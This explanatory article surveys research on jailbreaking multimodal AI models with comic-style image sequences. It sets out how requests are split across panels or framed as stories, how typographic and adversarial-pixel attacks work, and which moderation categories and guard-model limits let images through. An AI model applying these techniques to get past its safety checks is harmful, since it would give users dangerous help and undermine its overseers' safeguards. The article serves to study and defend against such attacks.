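# Comic-Style Image Sequences as a Jailbreak of Multimodal AI Models

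## How multimodal models read images and where safety checks sit

A multimodal model is a language model that accepts images as well as text. Developers train these models to decline harmful requests, and most current models do so when the request is typed in plain words. The same request can succeed when it comes as a short comic. *Structured Visual Narratives Undermine Safety Alignment in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Tan, Hu and Lee, 2026) describes a commercial model that refused to write a sexist email about a female colleague and offered to help with a professional one. When the researchers put the same aim into a three-panel comic and asked the model to complete the story, it wrote a step-by-step guide to treating the colleague as inferior. Larger trials show the same gap. *Sequential Comics for Jailbreaking Multimodal Large Language Models via Structured Visual Storytelling*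 (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven models on 806 harmful questions, both as text and as comics. OpenAI's GPT-4o gave a fully harmful answer to 2.6% of the typed questions and 78.5% of the comics. For the newer GPT-5, the figures were 3.9% and 47.3%.

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its safety training should make it refuse. *Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces the word to 2007, when people began to bypass the restrictions on the first iPhone. *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses against Multimodal Generative Models* (Liu, Cui and colleagues, 2024) describes the attacker's task as an optimisation problem, in which the attacker looks for an input x that maximises S_harm(M(x)), the harmfulness of the model's answer, while keeping S_tox(x), a score for how harmful the input itself looks, below a threshold ε. Comics help keep S_tox(x)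 low because the pictures can look mild to a filter and still carry a request that the model understands.

### From picture to tokens

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are short pieces, often a word or part of one, and turns each token into a long list of numbers (a vector). Pictures have to be converted into vectors differently, and most current models handle them with an image encoder, a projector and the language model itself. *The Alignment Illusion in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as the typical design.

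The image encoder is a neural network that turns a picture into numbers. It divides the picture into small square patches and produces a vector for each one, as *LLM Agents Can See Code Repositories* (2026) describes. It also records each patch's approximate position. The language model cannot use these vectors directly, so the projector, usually a small network, converts them. In *LLaVA-OneVision-1.5* (2025), an open model, the projector joins the vectors of four neighbouring patches and maps the result into the language model's word-vector space. The picture is then a run of tokens in the same sequence as the typed words, and every layer of the language model processes both together.

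The encoder in Qwen3-VL, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, uses patches 16 pixels wide, so it divides a picture of 896 by 896 pixels into 56 × 56 = 3,136 patches. The projector then compresses each two-by-two block of patches into one token, which leaves 784 tokens, the count *VTCBench* (2025) gives for a picture of this size. Each token is a vector rather than a word. If the picture shows a knife, the language model can work that out from the vectors, but a word filter has no token for "knife" to look up.

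The model can also read lettering in an image, which matters for comics with speech bubbles. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba's team first trained the projector alone on about 67 billion tokens of captioned pictures, visual knowledge and text-recognition data. They then trained the vision encoder, projector and language model together on about a trillion more tokens. The newer Qwen3.5 learned from interleaved text, images and video from the start. *Ovis-Embedding* (2026), which builds on Qwen3.5, still describes the same basic process, in which a vision encoder turns images into compact visual tokens that join the stream of text tokens.

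### Several images in one prompt

Tan and colleagues join their three comic panels into a single image, while Zhang and colleagues send a series of separate images. Length is not an obstacle to either method, since six panels of the size above would take 4,704 tokens, less than 2% of Qwen3-VL's context window.

*TestHallVQA* (Yu and Zhang, 2026) examines the source code and papers of common open models to determine how they process separate pictures. In older designs, such as LLaVA and InternVL, the encoder processes each picture independently and cuts large pictures into tiles, which it also processes independently. In the newer Qwen models, all the patches of one picture interact, but a mask blocks interaction between patches of different pictures. The encoder's position codes record height and width within a picture, but not which picture came first. The order of the pictures is represented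 only when their tokens are placed in a single sequence for the language model.

So the encoder has no representation of a story. It encodes a man at a desk, then a man at a door, and only the language model links the two. A safety check that works on each picture's encoding separately cannot detect a meaning that depends on that link. Yu and Zhang blame this design for some of the errors models make on multi-page exam papers, but they did not test safety. Their account also covers only open models. Commercial models may well work the same way, but their makers publish much less about them.

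### Refusal, and the filters on either side

A model learns to refuse requests after its main training. Developers fine-tune it on example conversations that include good refusals, then usually apply reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of answers and the model is trained towards the kind they prefer. *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (2026) lists these methods, along with safety instructions in the prompt, as the common ingredients of safety training. These methods give no guarantee for inputs unlike the training examples, and much of this work has concentrated on text. In *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality*, Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) conclude from attacks on six leading models that safety training on text does not automatically carry over to harmful intent expressed in pictures.

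In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much the typed words and the picture each contribute to a refusal. They tested ten open models on 472 harmful aims, combining three kinds of typed query with eight image conditions. When the typed query was harmful, five of the ten models refused more than 90% of the time, whatever the picture. The researchers then typed the same neutral request every time, asking for the steps of the activity in the picture, so that any harm had to come from the image. Depending on the model, refusal rates ranged from 10% to 93% for harmful scenes and from 62% to 100% for harmful words written into the picture. Li and colleagues infer that refusal depends mostly on text, including text the model can read in an image. That seems right, but they counted refusals, and a model that does not refuse a vague request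 about a harmful scene has not necessarily given harmful help.

A model's safety training may work less reliably on words in an image than on ordinary text, even when the model can read them. *Safe in Its Own Words* (2026) tested this with 100 harmful instructions on three multimodal reasoning models, each with written safety guidance in its prompt. When the instruction moved from the text into the image, the rate of harmful answers rose from 0% to 51.5% in LLaVA-CoT, from 2% to 21% in MiMo-VL-7B-RL and from 25.3% to 39.2% in R1-OneVision.

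Because refusal is unreliable, operators often put further checks around the model. An input filter examines the prompt before the model answers, and an output filter examines the answer before the user gets it. Either can be a guard model, a separate model that screens inputs or outputs for harm, such as Meta's Llama Guard 4. This 12-billion-parameter language model labels a prompt or an answer "safe" or "unsafe" and lists any categories of harm involved. According to the model card on Hugging Face's *Llama Guard 4 12B* page, input filtering stops harmful material early, while output filtering lets the model try to handle a bad prompt well and blocks only answers that turn out to be harmful. In Meta's internal tests, input filtering reduced violations more than output filtering did but produced more refusals.

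An input filter that reads only typed text misses content in pictures, and the typed part of a comic prompt may be no more than a request to continue the story. Filters that accept pictures can have a similar gap. OpenAI offers developers a free moderation service that scores both text and images, but according to its guide, only six of its thirteen harm categories cover images: three for self-harm, two for violence and one for sexual content. The other seven, which include hate, harassment and advice on committing crimes, apply only to text, so an image-only prompt scores 0 on all seven. A comic about how to commit fraud could therefore pass unflagged if it showed no blood or nudity. The service is an optional add-on for developers, so ChatGPT does not necessarily have the same gaps.

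Some safety classifiers are also limited in how many images they can check together. The vision version of Llama Guard 3 could take only one, so when Meta compared it with Llama Guard 4 on prompts with several images, it received only the last. With a comic, it would have to judge the whole story by the final panel. Llama Guard 4 can take several images, but most of its multi-image training examples had two to five, and Meta warns that its performance may vary on much longer sets.

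Output is easier for defenders to check than input because, however the request arrived, a useful harmful answer is normally ordinary text, which filters handle best. Azulay and colleagues found that standard text classifiers could flag the harmful answers to their visual attacks even when the images had passed input checks. But OpenAI's service delivers its scores only once the whole answer exists, so an application that displays text as the model writes it will show the answer before the score arrives. The filter can also flag a refusal that discusses the harm.

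### What a success rate counts

Almost every result in this field is an attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests for which a model gives a harmful answer. A judge, either a person or, far more often, another model, decides which answers are harmful. This can be hard because answers range from a clean refusal to full help. For example, the comic answer about the female colleague gives steps for behaving in a sexist way, but its tone reads at least partly as mockery of sexists.

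The scoring rule also differs between studies. Zhang and colleagues tried each question up to five times and had GPT-4 score each answer from 1 to 5. Their attack success rate is the share of questions for which at least one attempt scored 5. Repeated attempts raise this rate considerably. If an attack worked one time in five and the attempts were independent, at least one of five attempts would succeed in 67% of cases (1 − 0.8⁵). Azulay and colleagues also allowed five tries, but used a panel of three judge models and took the lowest score when the panel could not agree.

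Tan and colleagues take one answer per comic and count it as harmful if at least two of three judge models classify it that way. Because they created up to five versions of the comic for each request, they also report an ensemble success rate, the share of requests for which at least one version succeeds. On Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best single version succeeded for 75% of requests, and the ensemble rate was 90%. The plain-text requests succeeded 14.5% of the time. They had only one try each, so the fairer comparison is with the 75%, which is still much higher.

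An attack's success rate also depends on the safety checks around the model. Zhang and colleagues reached OpenAI's models through Microsoft's Azure service, which adds a moderation layer. Their 78.5% for GPT-4o is therefore the rate at which comics got past both the model and that layer. When an open model runs on a researcher's own computer, the model's refusal may be the only barrier.

### The spread request and the story frame

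Both of these studies describe their method as a comic jailbreak, but the comics are built on different principles.

Zhang and colleagues use what can be called a spread request, which is divided among several panels so that no single panel states it. One language model breaks the harmful question into parts, such as the aim and the steps, and an image generator draws them as scenes. The target model has to reconstruct the request from the sequence. The researchers describe the individual panels as innocuous, but the opening panel establishes the objective and the later ones show the stages of carrying it out. How innocuous the opening panel looks by itself depends on how openly it states the aim.

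Tan and colleagues' comics use a story frame, in which one panel states the whole request and the others only supply context. The first two panels introduce a character and a situation, and the researchers rejected any template in which those panels gave away the goal. The third panel contains the request in a few readable words, so the model does not have to piece it together from several panels. This makes a story frame similar to the older typographic attack, which puts the words of a request into an image, except that a story frame surrounds those words with a plot.

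Story frames and spread requests call for different defences. A panel-by-panel check scores each image alone. If it can read lettering, it has a fair chance of catching a story frame, because one of the images contains everything it needs. But it may find nothing wrong with any panel of a well-made spread request. Catching that kind of request takes a whole-sequence check, which scores all the panels and the accompanying text together and has to follow the story about as well as the target model does.

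## Earlier image attacks: altered pixels, typed words and single pictures

By 2023, about two years before the comic studies, researchers were using images to get past models' refusals. These early attacks used altered pixels, words typed into an image, or single pictures of something harmful. Each type puts the forbidden content in a different place, so a different safety check might find it.

### Altered pixels

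To a computer, an image is a grid of numbers. Small changes to many of those numbers can alter what a neural network does with the image, while a person sees little or no difference. Computer-vision researchers call such an image an adversarial example and have studied the problem for over a decade. Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, applied the idea to models that chat. They took a picture of a panda and 66 insulting sentences about a gender, a race and humanity in general, then adjusted the pixels until an open model, MiniGPT-4, became more likely to write those sentences. Formally, they searched for the image x that minimises

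−Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | x),

where yᵢ is one of the sentences and p(yᵢ | x) is the probability that the model writes it after seeing x. In the faintest version, no colour value could move by more than 16 steps on a scale of 0 to 255.

The altered panda contains no request, so the attacker sends it with a harmful request typed in plain words, which the model becomes more willing to answer. The effect went well beyond insults. Qi and colleagues tried 40 harmful instructions and checked the answers by hand. MiniGPT-4 gave harmful answers to instructions about violence and crime 50.1% of the time with the ordinary panda and 80.0% of the time with the faintest alteration.

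This kind of search needs access to the model's internals because it calculates how each pixel affects the output. An attacker targeting a commercial model has to build the image on an open model and hope that it carries over, which it often does only weakly. An image made for MiniGPT-4 raised a LLaVA model's share of toxic outputs from 9.2% to 17.9%, while an image made for that LLaVA model raised it to 52.3%.

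Cui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, tried to close this gap with UltraBreak, an attack that uses one image for many typed requests. The search for this image favours patterns that still work when it is shifted, rotated or resized. The resulting pattern has rough letter-like shapes that a person can see, but they don't spell out a request. The researchers built the image on one small open model and tested it on four others with 315 harmful questions. The average success rate was 72%, compared with 41% for the same typed wording without the image.

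Qi and colleagues tested a defence called DiffPure, which adds random noise to an image to disrupt the attacker's pattern, then uses an image generator to restore a clean picture. They measured how often MiniGPT-4 wrote something toxic when continuing 1,225 provocative prompts. The rate was 34.8% with the unaltered panda image and 67.2% with the most heavily altered one. DiffPure reduced the higher rate to between 30% and 39%, depending on the amount of noise. It worked less well on the faintest alteration, where the rate fell from 53.6% to between 38% and 50%. They also warn that attackers may find ways around the defence, and that it can't protect an open model running on an attacker's own computer.

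A text filter may also catch the harmful request, since it appears in the typed prompt. With a comic, however, the typed prompt can be harmless, and removing noise from the images doesn't change the story.

### Words typed into an image

In the best-known typographic attack, *FigStep*, Gong, Ran and colleagues (2023) put the forbidden request into an image as plain black lettering on white, which required no pixel calculations. The typed prompt was harmless by itself and asked the model to complete what the image had left unfinished. They tested 500 harmful questions on six open models, with five tries per question. The average success rate was 82.5%, against 44.8% when they typed the questions. They also compared FigStep with Qi and colleagues' pixel-altering method on 150 questions that had never succeeded against one version of MiniGPT-4 when typed. FigStep succeeded on 38% to 86% of them,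 depending on the topic, and the pixel-altering method on 6% to 30%.

FigStep works partly because it moves the forbidden words from the text into an image. In a smaller test with 50 questions, Gong and colleagues typed out everything that FigStep normally divides between image and text. This worked 60% of the time on LLaVA, 30% on MiniGPT-4 and 0% on CogVLM. With the forbidden words in the image, the rates were 92%, 90% and 82%. When the researchers instead put the original question in an image and asked the model to answer it, the rates fell to 0%, 26% and 4%. Asking the model to complete something therefore seems to matter as well, and a comic prompt that asks for the rest of a story also does this.

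A defender can run text recognition on the image and pass the result to a text filter. In 2023, an off-the-shelf tool read the words in 89% of FigStep images, but a Llama 2 model acting as the filter flagged only 40% of the extracted texts as harmful, and OpenAI's moderation service flagged 30%. Better filters should help, but Gong and colleagues showed that the attack still worked with barely visible lettering designed to defeat text recognition. Disrupting the pixels does little against large, clear words. Adding random noise left FigStep's success rate at 92% on LLaVA and lowered it by four to six points on the other two models.

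OpenAI had already put a text-recognition check in front of GPT-4V, its first widely available model with vision, and FigStep succeeded against that model only 34% of the time. Gong and colleagues responded by cutting the forbidden phrase into meaningless fragments, putting each fragment in its own image and asking the model to join them. The success rate rose to 70% on GPT-4V and from 48% to 62% on GPT-4o. This was an early example of spreading a request across several images, using pieces of words instead of scenes. Reading each image separately would not reveal the phrase, but a check that joined the fragments first could detect it.

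### Single pictures

The third family relies on what a picture shows. *MM-SafetyBench* (2023) introduced a set of harmful requests with matching images. The researchers first paired each harmful typed question with either a relevant picture from Google or a random, irrelevant one. LLaVA-1.5 refused or gave a warning when the picture was irrelevant, but attacks succeeded significantly more often when it was relevant. The researchers suggest that a relevant picture activates the part of the model that connects vision to language, which developers usually train without safety data. That is plausible, but counting refusals can't confirm what happened inside the model. The finished benchmark uses generated pictures of the subject, typed keywords, or both.

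HADES, an attack from *Images are Achilles' Heel of Alignment* (2024), replaces the harmful part of the typed text with a pointer to the image and makes the image itself more harmful. A single-image classifier, which labels one picture as harmful or not, is therefore well suited to detecting HADES. However, the classifier has to cover the relevant kind of harm, and OpenAI's moderation service, for example, does not cover every kind.

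More recent work suggests that the picture need not look so alarming. Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Scenes as an Attack Surface* that modern models detect pictures of harmful objects fairly easily but have more trouble with coherent scenes. In one of their examples, GPT-5.6 refused a request about corrupting a model's training data when it came with a picture of related objects, but answered when the picture showed a whole machine-learning workflow.

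Their controlled test supports only part of this argument. It used 50 reworded harmful requests, all of which the small open model Qwen3-VL-8B refused without a picture. The model complied with 40% when the picture showed a single related object, 66% with several objects and 76% with a coherent scene. The difference between several objects and a scene was not statistically significant (p = 0.27). Still, scenes are likely to be harder for a classifier to flag. A picture of a machine-learning workflow contains no weapon or blood, and its role in a harmful request is clear only from the typed question.

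### How the spread request differs

The table compares the three older families of attack with the spread request. The last column gives the check that in principle best fits each attack, though the tests above show that none of these checks is always reliable.

| Attack | Where the forbidden meaning lies | Is one image enough to see it? | Which check should work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered pixels | Usually in the typed request; the image only weakens refusal | No, the request is not in the image | Noise removal, plus a filter on the typed text |
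| Typed words | In readable words inside the image | Yes, unless the words are split over several images | Text recognition followed by a text filter |
| Single picture | In what the picture shows, often with typed keywords or a typed question | Often, though the typed text may be needed | Single-image classifier, preferably one that also reads the prompt |
| Spread request | In the connection between panels | No | Whole-sequence check |

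Real attacks don't always fit a single category. Comics often contain captions and speech bubbles, so a comic, like story frames, can be partly a typographic attack. A request spread across several panels may also leave clues in the captions, but a text filter could fail to flag any single caption, and a wordless comic would contain no text to check. When comics with text succeed, the success rate alone isn't enough to tell whether the story or the words made the attack work.

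The older types of attack also overlap. MM-SafetyBench combines pictures with keywords, and Gong and colleagues combined FigStep with altered pixels. They adjusted an image of random noise until the model's encoder represented it much like an image of the forbidden words. The request is hidden in the pixels, so a person sees no lettering and text recognition would find none. On MiniGPT-4, this version worked about as well as ordinary FigStep, but the attacker needs access to the encoder.

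Wu and colleagues' full attack, another mixture, divides a request into several questions, each with its own picture, and sends them to the model in separate conversations. Another model then assembles the answers. A whole-sequence check that examines one conversation at a time would never receive the complete request.

### Success rates on newer models

Most of the original results come from models that are now several generations old. Azulay and colleagues reran FigStep, HADES and the three MM-SafetyBench variants on six newer models for comparison with their own attacks. They used requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful tasks. These are the success rates with up to five tries, in per cent:

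| Model | FigStep | HADES | MM-SafetyBench: picture | MM-SafetyBench: keywords | MM-SafetyBench: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 3.8 | 2.0 | 10.8 | 5.7 | 6.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.1 | 13.1 | 7.6 | 5.0 | 6.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10.1 | 12.0 | 22.2 | 11.9 | 20.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.9 | 9.0 | 6.3 | 5.0 | 11.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 49.1 | 11.0 | 48.7 | 33.3 | 44.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 11.3 | 32.0 | 56.3 | 37.7 | 60.8 |

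The older attacks are now much less effective against GPT-5.2 and the two Gemini models, but FigStep still succeeded on nearly half the requests with Claude Haiku 4.5. Resistance to one attack also doesn't reliably predict resistance to another. Qwen3-VL-32B resisted FigStep well but was vulnerable to pictures with keywords, while the opposite was true of Claude Haiku 4.5. The results don't include the same requests typed as plain text, so it is unclear how much of each success rate is due to the image.

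Small open models remain vulnerable to FigStep in its original form. Cui and colleagues tested it on five of them and found an average success rate of 67%, compared with 41% for typed questions. The exception was LLaVA 1.6, on which FigStep succeeded less often than plain text (48% against 80%).

Altered-pixel attacks do poorly on large commercial models. UltraBreak succeeded 26% of the time on GPT-5, compared with 24% for the same requests with no attack. On Claude Sonnet 4.5 it succeeded 20% of the time, compared with 30% with no attack. Cui and colleagues point out that both models are far larger than the one they used to build the image, and they lacked the computing power to try a bigger one. They also reran Qi and colleagues' attack, which did not raise the success rate on either model. That result is weaker evidence, because their version performed badly even on the model they had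 built it for.

The threat is more immediate for small models that businesses run themselves. *FIU researchers reveal how altered images can bypass AI safeguards* (Zimmerman, 2026) describes a method from Florida International University that nearly doubled the number of harmful responses in tests. The researchers used BLIP-2, an open model from 2023, so the finding is weak evidence about the strongest current systems.

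Typographic attacks have remained more effective because attackers have changed how they present the words. In *PHANTOM*, Gallivanone, Khodadadi and colleagues (2026) built a dataset of 47,524 ready-made attacks on open models and tried samples of 1,100 per method on commercial ones. One method arranges the request as a flowchart, and another, called MML, disguises the words before putting them in the image. Flowcharts succeeded 71% of the time on GPT-5.5, 67% on Claude Opus 4.8 and 37% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. For MML, the rates were 85%, 15% and 43%. Results from three successive versions of Claude Opus suggest that a model can improve against one format without improving much against another. Between Opus 4.6 and 4.8, MML's success rate fell from 56% to 15%, while the flowchart rate fell only from 71% to 67%.

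These figures are not directly comparable with those from Azulay and colleagues, who counted only full, usable answers as successes. Gallivanone and colleagues used a single automated judge and note that the harmful content often appeared within longer, mostly harmless answers. A model that tends to write long answers can therefore score worse. Still, differences in scoring probably don't fully explain the gap between 3.8% for FigStep on GPT-5.2 and 71% for flowcharts on GPT-5.5.

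Single pictures can still jailbreak recent models, though success depends heavily on the subject. Wu and colleagues tested 400 pairs of scenes and typed questions. On GPT-5.6 Luna, the success rate was 11% for illegal activity and 82% for malware. The rates were similar on Claude Haiku 4.5 (13% and 75%) and higher on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite (55% and 95%).

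## How a forbidden meaning can arise from harmless panels

A request spread across several panels works only if the model can infer its meaning from the pictures together. People make this kind of inference whenever they read a comic, and researchers were studying how they do it long before anyone used comics to attack AI models.

### How readers fill the gaps

The cartoonist Scott McCloud gave the process its best-known name, closure, in *Understanding Comics* (1993). He defined it as the "phenomenon of observing the parts but perceiving the whole" (quoted in Middlebury's *Closure in comics*). Each panel shows one moment, and the reader supplies what happens between one panel and the next. McCloud explains that readers do this because "experience tells you something must be there" (quoted in Hooded Utilitarian's *What It Really Takes to Get from Here to There*).

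In *Being explicit about the implicit* (2019), the cognitive scientist Neil Cohn discusses a three-panel strip that works this way. The first panel shows an owl. In the second, a mouse remarks on how cute the owl is. In the third, the mouse's tail is in the owl's mouth. The strip never shows the owl eating the mouse. The reader infers this event from what comes before and after it, which psychologists call a bridging inference.

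Cohn considers closure too vague because it treats all gaps alike. His alternative, visual narrative grammar, gives panels roles in a story somewhat as grammar gives words roles in a sentence. An Establisher introduces the characters, an Initial begins the action, a Peak shows the climax and a Release shows the aftermath. The owl strip has two Initials and a Release, but no Peak. An artist can also fill the Peak's place with something milder, such as a star-shaped burst, a sound effect or an onlooker's startled face. For example, one panel can show a boiling kettle to stand for someone losing their temper, and the next can show a black eye. An image classifier that checks for violence would detect only a kettle in the panel that stands for the violence.

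Cohn (2014) argues in *The architecture of visual narrative comprehension* that links between neighbouring panels are not enough to explain how people understand comics. Panels form groups, and a panel can depend on one that came several places earlier. In one strip, the story stays coherent when three panels that form a group are removed, but becomes awkward when the three removed panels straddle two groups. A safety check that compared each panel only with its neighbour could therefore miss part of the meaning.

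Cohn, Paczynski and colleagues (2012), in *(Pea)nuts and bolts of visual narrative*, tested whether structure and meaning both contribute to how people understand a sequence of panels. Participants viewed normal comics, scrambled comics, sequences with a story structure but unrelated content, and sequences with a common theme but no story structure. People watching for a particular panel responded fastest in normal sequences and slowest in scrambled ones, with the other two types in between. The researchers also recorded the N400, a brain response associated with access to meaning, which tends to be larger when something is harder to fit into its context. It shrank from panel to panel only in the normal sequences, which suggests that meaning accumulates when a sequence has both a theme and a structure.

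Klomberg and Cohn (2022), in *Picture perfect peaks*, measured how much readers can infer from incomplete strips, using 30 wordless four-panel *Peanuts* strips. One group of 47 people saw the first two panels and said what would happen next. On average, 38% named the right event. Another group of 49 saw everything except the third panel, which contained the main event, and 60% named it, so seeing the aftermath helped considerably. But the second figure ranged from 4% to 98% between strips, which means that for some strips almost nobody could infer the missing event. Anyone who spreads a request across panels faces the same difficulty.

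Reading comics also takes some learning. Cohn (2019) reviews research across cultures and age groups in *Visual narrative comprehension* and concludes that picture sequences require more decoding than people commonly assume. A model that recognises everything in each picture might still fail to follow the story.

### How well models follow comics

In early 2025, most models did fail. In *ComicsPAP*, Vivoli, Llabrés and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose the missing panel of a comic from several candidates. Only the Qwen2.5-VL models beat random guessing, which would have scored 24%, and the larger ones scored higher. *Beyond Single Frames* (2025) also found that models did much worse than people on comic strips, in tests that included predicting the next frame and reordering shuffled frames.

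Reordering panels has since become a common test, but scores depend heavily on the comics. In *Humor in Pixels* (2025), GPT-4o put 61.4% of comics in the right order and Gemini 1.5 Pro 64.5%. In *CHROMIC* (Hou, Lin and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o ordered only 39.9% correctly, although no comic had more than four panels. It also answered 50.7% of the multiple-choice questions about the stories correctly, where guessing would score 25%.

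Gan, Brown and colleagues reported in *ComicVQA* (July 2026) that the best commercial models chose the right missing panel 62.6% of the time and sorted panels correctly 46.4% of the time. People scored over 83% on both tasks. They also found that models mostly relied on coarse clues about time and struggled with fine visual detail.

A month later, Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Order Matters*, published results for newer models on Chinese memes with several panels. The main test used 868 memes in which the order matters. With the panels shuffled, Gemini 3.1 Pro recovered a correct order for 75.2% and GPT-5.5 for 57.8%, compared with 19.4% for random guessing. On a subset of about 250 memes, the researchers also showed the panels in their proper order and asked the same question. These are the percentages of correct answers:

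| Model | Panels in proper order | Panels shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5 | 73.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 92.9 | 51.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 85.7 | 23.5 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 97.2 | 10.4 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 92.8 | 4.8 |

The high scores in the first column are weak evidence of comprehension, because a model can get full marks there by repeating the order it was given. InternVL probably did much the same with the shuffled panels, which would explain why it scored below chance. The two commercial models clearly did more than repeat the given order. Both did much worse on strips of seven panels or more (24% for Gemini and 16% for GPT-5.5), but seven panels can be arranged in 5,040 orders, and one misplaced panel can make an answer wrong.

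These tests are harder than following a typical comic jailbreak, because an attacker sends the panels in the right order and can choose a simple story. Zhang and colleagues also put dialogue or narration inside their panels, so the target model had less to infer than it would from a wordless strip. A model can therefore be poor at sorting panels and still understand an attacker's comic. GPT-5.5 is no longer OpenAI's newest model, so the scores may understate what current models can do.

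### Low scores for the panels, a high score for the story

Suppose a safety check gives each panel a score s(pᵢ), its estimate of the probability that the panel belongs to a forbidden request. The check blocks the comic if any panel scores above a threshold τ. The weakness of this method is that

s(pᵢ) < τ for every panel does not imply s(p₁, …, pₙ) < τ,

where the last score is for the whole sequence. Several pieces of weak evidence can add up to strong evidence.

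For example, an office AI assistant might have access to everyone's messages and instructions not to reveal surprise parties. A user sends it a four-panel comic and asks what will happen on Friday. In the first three panels, a woman buys candles, checks a colleague's calendar, and hides a box. In the fourth, friends wait in a dark room. People buy candles and hide boxes for many reasons, so no single panel is convincing evidence of a party.

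Suppose that 1% of the comics sent to the assistant are about a surprise party, so the odds of a party start at 1 to 99. Suppose also that each of these panels is five times as likely to appear in such a comic as in any other. By Bayes' rule, each panel then multiplies the odds of a party by five.

| Panels taken into account | Odds of a party | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 : 99 | 1% |
| One | 5 : 99 | 4.8% |
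| Two | 25 : 99 | 20% |
| Three | 125 : 99 | 56% |
| Four | 625 : 99 | 86% |

A check that looks at each panel separately gives each of the four a 4.8% probability of indicating a party. If it blocks anything above 50%, it lets the comic through, even though the four panels together make a party very likely.

The calculation assumes that, once we know whether the comic is about a party, seeing one panel makes the others neither more nor less likely. Real stories often break this assumption. Someone preparing an ordinary birthday at home might both buy candles and hide a present, so those two panels partly repeat the same evidence. If, because of such overlap, the four panels together multiplied the odds by 100 instead of 625, the probability would be 50%. If the last three panels added nothing to the first, it would stay at 4.8%. Panels can also reinforce one another, which would push the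 probability above 86%.

The result also depends on the other assumptions. If only 0.1% of comics were about parties, the four panels would give a 38% probability of a party comic. If instead each panel were only twice as likely in a party comic as in other comics, the probability would be 14%. The example shows that sequence scores can differ greatly from panel scores, but not how often they do in practice.

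A system that scores the panels separately could still avoid this particular failure. If the scores were accurate and the panels independent, it could multiply the evidence from each panel and get the same 86%. But this works only when each panel contains some evidence of its own.

### When only the order matters

Suppose a user sends the assistant two panels. In one, Maya asks the assistant why her friends bought candles, and the user wants the assistant to write the reply. In the other, her friends jump out and shout "Surprise!" An honest reply gives the secret away if Maya's question comes first, but spoils nothing if the shouting comes first, because the party has already happened.

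The two comics contain the same pictures in a different order. A check that scores each picture alone and then takes the highest score, the average or the product gets the same result for both comics, so no threshold can separate them. To tell them apart, the check must use the order of the panels.

Order is often this important in real comics. Three annotators judged that rearranging the panels would destroy the joke or make the meme incomprehensible in 868 (71.5%) of the 1,214 memes that Li and colleagues collected. The figure may be lower for other kinds of comics, since jokes depend so much on the setup coming before the punchline. Instructions also depend on order, but someone might still recognise their subject if the steps were shuffled.

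### Why a stricter panel check fails

To catch the party comic, the panel-by-panel check would need a threshold low enough to block every picture that scores 4.8% or more. A score of 4.8% means that more than 95% of the pictures with that score are innocent.

Suppose a suspicious sign, such as candles or a hidden box, appears in half of the panels in party comics and a tenth of the panels in other comics, which keeps the ratio at five to one. Suppose also that 100 out of 10,000 panels come from party comics. The stricter check would then flag 50 panels from party comics and 990 from other comics, or about 20 irrelevant panels for every relevant one.

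The result is worse for whole comics, because each panel adds another chance of a false alarm. If the check blocks any four-panel comic with at least one suspicious sign, and the signs occur independently, it blocks 94% of party comics (1 − 0.5⁴) and 34% of innocent ones (1 − 0.9⁴). Out of 10,000 comics, it would block roughly 94 about a party and 3,405 that are not. False alarms would be even more common with longer comics, and an office that uses the assistant for ordinary work would probably switch the check off.

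A stricter threshold also wouldn't separate Maya's two comics, because the check would still have to block both or allow both. A person who knows the threshold can draw milder panels and use more of them. If each panel were only twice as likely in a party comic, its score would be 2%, but ten such panels could still bring the probability to 91% if they were independent.

### Safe pictures with safe words

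The same problem arises with a picture and a sentence instead of several panels. The best-known test is the Hateful Memes challenge, which Kiela and colleagues at Facebook released in 2020 with about 10,000 memes. For many of the hateful ones, they made a harmless twin by changing either the picture or the caption. In a mild example, a caption telling someone how many people love them is kind above a cheering crowd but cruel above an empty desert.

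The same caption appears in both versions, so a system can't tell from the caption alone which one is hateful, and the same is true of a picture that appears with two captions. Adding separate scores for picture and text therefore fails here, as it does with Maya's comics. People classified 84.7% of the memes correctly, compared with 64.7% for the best model Kiela and colleagues tested. That model is now very old, so the challenge's lasting contribution is its design, which prevents a system from succeeding by reading the caption alone.

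Wang and colleagues applied the idea to requests in 2024. Their benchmark, SIUO (Safe Inputs but Unsafe Output), contains 167 handmade cases in areas such as self-harm, privacy and illegal activity. In each case, the picture and the text are safe by themselves, but the natural answer to the two together is unsafe. For example, someone might send a photo of themselves on the edge of a roof and ask for encouragement to take the next step. GPT-4V gave a safe answer in only a little over half of the cases.

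SIUO differs from a jailbreak in that some of its cases involve people who are at risk themselves and are not trying to trick anybody, so a model can fail because it didn't notice the danger. A comic jailbreak succeeds only if the model understands the request well enough to give useful help. Failure on SIUO is therefore evidence that models can miss a combined meaning, while a successful comic jailbreak suggests that the model grasped at least part of the meaning and answered anyway.

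Some combinations are hard to put into words. *Visual Exclusivity Attacks* (Zhang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) defines a class of harmful requests in which the typed text is not enough and even a detailed description of the picture doesn't supply what is missing. A check that screens only captions of the images could let such a request through, because the relevant detail lies in how the parts of the picture relate to each other.

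Both older benchmarks pair one picture with one piece of text, so they test a single link. A comic can give a model more to work out because it can require several links, and their order can matter. The two benchmarks do not measure how much harder this makes detection.

### What a whole-sequence reader could still do

These arguments apply to checks that examine the pieces separately. A model that answers a comic prompt, however, receives every panel in order, along with the typed text. If it reconstructs a forbidden request well enough to help, it also has enough information to refuse. In the party example, an assistant that has worked out what the friends are planning can keep the plan secret.

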